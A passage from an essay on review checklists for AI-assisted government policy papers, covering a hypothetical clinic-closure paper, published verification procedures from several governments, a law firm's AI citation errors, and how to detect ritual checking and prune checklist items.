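The first aide reads out "cost per visit, mobile clinic". The second opens the trial's evaluation, finds the table and writes "$83, 2025, page 14". The first aide turns to page 22 of the paper, sees $38 and writes "does not match". The paper goes back, because the corrected figure reverses the argument about cost. With the twenty-item list, an aide could have looked at the same $38, found it plausible and ticked "Figures checked".

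Now suppose all the figures are right, and the case for closing the clinics rests on a shortage of nurses. The paper compares closing them with keeping them open five days a week. It omits the option of opening each clinic two days a week, which would need fewer nurses and might suit patients better.

The aides ask the official who runs the clinics for the options. The official names two, closing the clinics or keeping them open, because the department has argued about those for a year. The references exist and the quotations are accurate. When asked which option came second, the minister answers, "Keeping all twelve open, page 31, not enough nurses." All the answers are true, but the paper still goes to the cabinet without the best option.

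The minister might have thought of shorter opening hours when she wrote down what she expected. A nurse from one of the clinics might have suggested them if anyone had asked. But the list depends on somebody having the idea.

### How published procedures compare

Several governments have published rules for staff who use AI, but many of these rules resemble the twenty-item list. Australia's Department of Finance tells staff to "verify outputs and challenge results". New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2025) tells users of its AI tool, Paerata, to verify sources and edit the output for accuracy before using it in work such as policy papers. Both instructions are sensible, but neither includes recording what the checks found.

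The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) is more specific. In its example for low-risk internal documents, the reviewer scans the text and verifies the facts that would cause harm if wrong, including names, dates, amounts and citations. The minister's third question applies the same principle. Oregon also requires agencies to specify what people must review, who may review it and who gives final approval.

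The main difference is in the evidence a review leaves behind. Oregon makes a review log optional and accepts an ordinary sign-off in many cases. Its last check is whether the reviewer can honestly say, "I am responsible for this." A reviewer could say that truthfully without opening the document, because the statement establishes who takes the blame, not whether the figures are right. A reviewer who has to write "$83, 2025, page 14" must get those details from somewhere.

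Oregon's lighter procedure may still be right for the documents in its example, since few internal memos warrant four hours of staff time. Oregon calls for more detailed requirements and safeguards in higher-risk cases, which could well include a paper about closing clinics.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell required its lawyers to complete two training modules before using AI tools, and tracked who had finished them. In the training, the firm told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. The firm still filed a court motion with about 42 inaccuracies. The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that the firm's AI policy had not been followed, that its review process had missed the false citations, and that opposing lawyers found them.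 The firm's training records could show that its lawyers had heard the rule, but not which cases they had opened.

Wingate's rule about printing every cited case comes closer to the aides' list. His clerks also verify the results of their citation-checking software, which contains AI. But a printed case proves only that the case exists. Someone still has to find the passage that supports the claim, so the aides must copy the original words and note where they appear.

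Offices also have to decide which documents need the checklist. The Australian finance department requires staff to disclose AI use when it significantly influences policy or advice, but not for routine drafting that a staff member reviews and approves, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*. The local courts in Washington, DC, let supervisors set disclosure rules for their own teams (DC Courts, 2025). The South African Home Affairs department plans to add AI checks and declarations to its approval process.

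A declaration works only if people make it. Malatsi blamed his department's failure partly on "non-disclosure", and the intern in Neals's chambers didn't disclose using ChatGPT either. It would be safer for the health department to run the list on every paper that goes to the cabinet, including those written without AI, since human authors get figures wrong too.

### Signs that the list has become a ritual

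Staff can fake written answers too, particularly after a long run of sound papers. The department can look for this in records it already has.

Speed is the simplest sign that people skipped the checks. If the aides finish 60 references in ten minutes, they averaged ten seconds on each and can't have opened them all properly. If the minister answers five questions in under a minute, she probably hasn't looked up any page numbers. Slow answers are weaker evidence that the checks were done, because someone may have left the form open while doing something else.

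Repeated wording is another clue. The runner-up might be "do nothing, too expensive" in paper after paper, or the entry for what staff could not confirm might always be "none". If the minister's expected recommendation always matches the paper's, down to the phrasing, someone may be filling it in after reading the summary.

The number of papers sent back is harder to interpret. Suppose the department checks 40 papers in a year and returns none. If one paper in ten had a fault that a careful check would find, all 40 would be clean less than 2 per cent of the time, so somebody is probably not checking. But if only one in fifty had such a fault, all 40 would be clean about 45 per cent of the time. The department therefore needs its own estimate of how often drafts are wrong, which it could get by having someone outside the minister's office check a few papers thoroughly each year.

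Faults that outsiders find after release are stronger evidence. Malatsi's department learned of its false references from the press, and opposing lawyers found the errors in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion. The health department should trace each such fault back to the completed form. It would learn more from one form that lists "page 14" for a figure that isn't there than from many forms with nothing obviously wrong.

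Hopkins wants organisations to know whether reviewers can catch realistic failures under their normal working conditions. The department could test this with planted faults, such as an altered quotation or a reference to a report that doesn't exist. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. The tester must plant the fault in a separate copy that nobody can file, and tell the aides the result the same day.

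A few tests can reveal a serious problem but can't prove that the list works well. If the aides caught all twelve faults in a year of monthly tests, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 22 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. But if they missed four of the first six, that would be reason enough to change something.

### Taking items off

The department will be tempted to add an item after every embarrassment. A fixed limit on length would force it to drop an old item for each new one, but it also needs rules for removing items when nobody is proposing a new one.

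Once a year, someone should count what each item caught and how long it took. An item that has caught nothing is a candidate for removal, but the count doesn't show whether the error is rare or people have stopped looking for it. Planting an error in a draft helps to tell which. If the aides miss it, they should rewrite the item or change who does the check, because removing the item would hide the failure. If they catch it, the error may really be rare, and the office can consider whether the check is worth the time.

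Suppose the item on quotations and laws takes 40 minutes per paper and has found no errors in 40 papers, after about 27 hours of checking. The error rate could plausibly still be as high as about 7 per cent, and an invented quotation in a cabinet paper could be very damaging. The office might keep the check for quotations from named people and for laws that give the minister her powers, and drop it for the rest. If an item on formatting had the same record, the office should drop it entirely.

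Some items should come off the checklist even though they catch errors. If software can reliably confirm that each reference exists, the aides no longer need to check this by hand. They would still have to check that the source supports the claim, and occasionally test the software with a false reference. If staff keep answering an item with "not available yet", it belongs later in the process.

The department can record its reasons for removing an item and have the minister approve the change, so that nobody has to fear being blamed for it. It could also start by removing the item for three months, while someone outside the office keeps checking a sample of papers for the error the item was meant to catch. If the error appears in the sample, the item goes back on the list.
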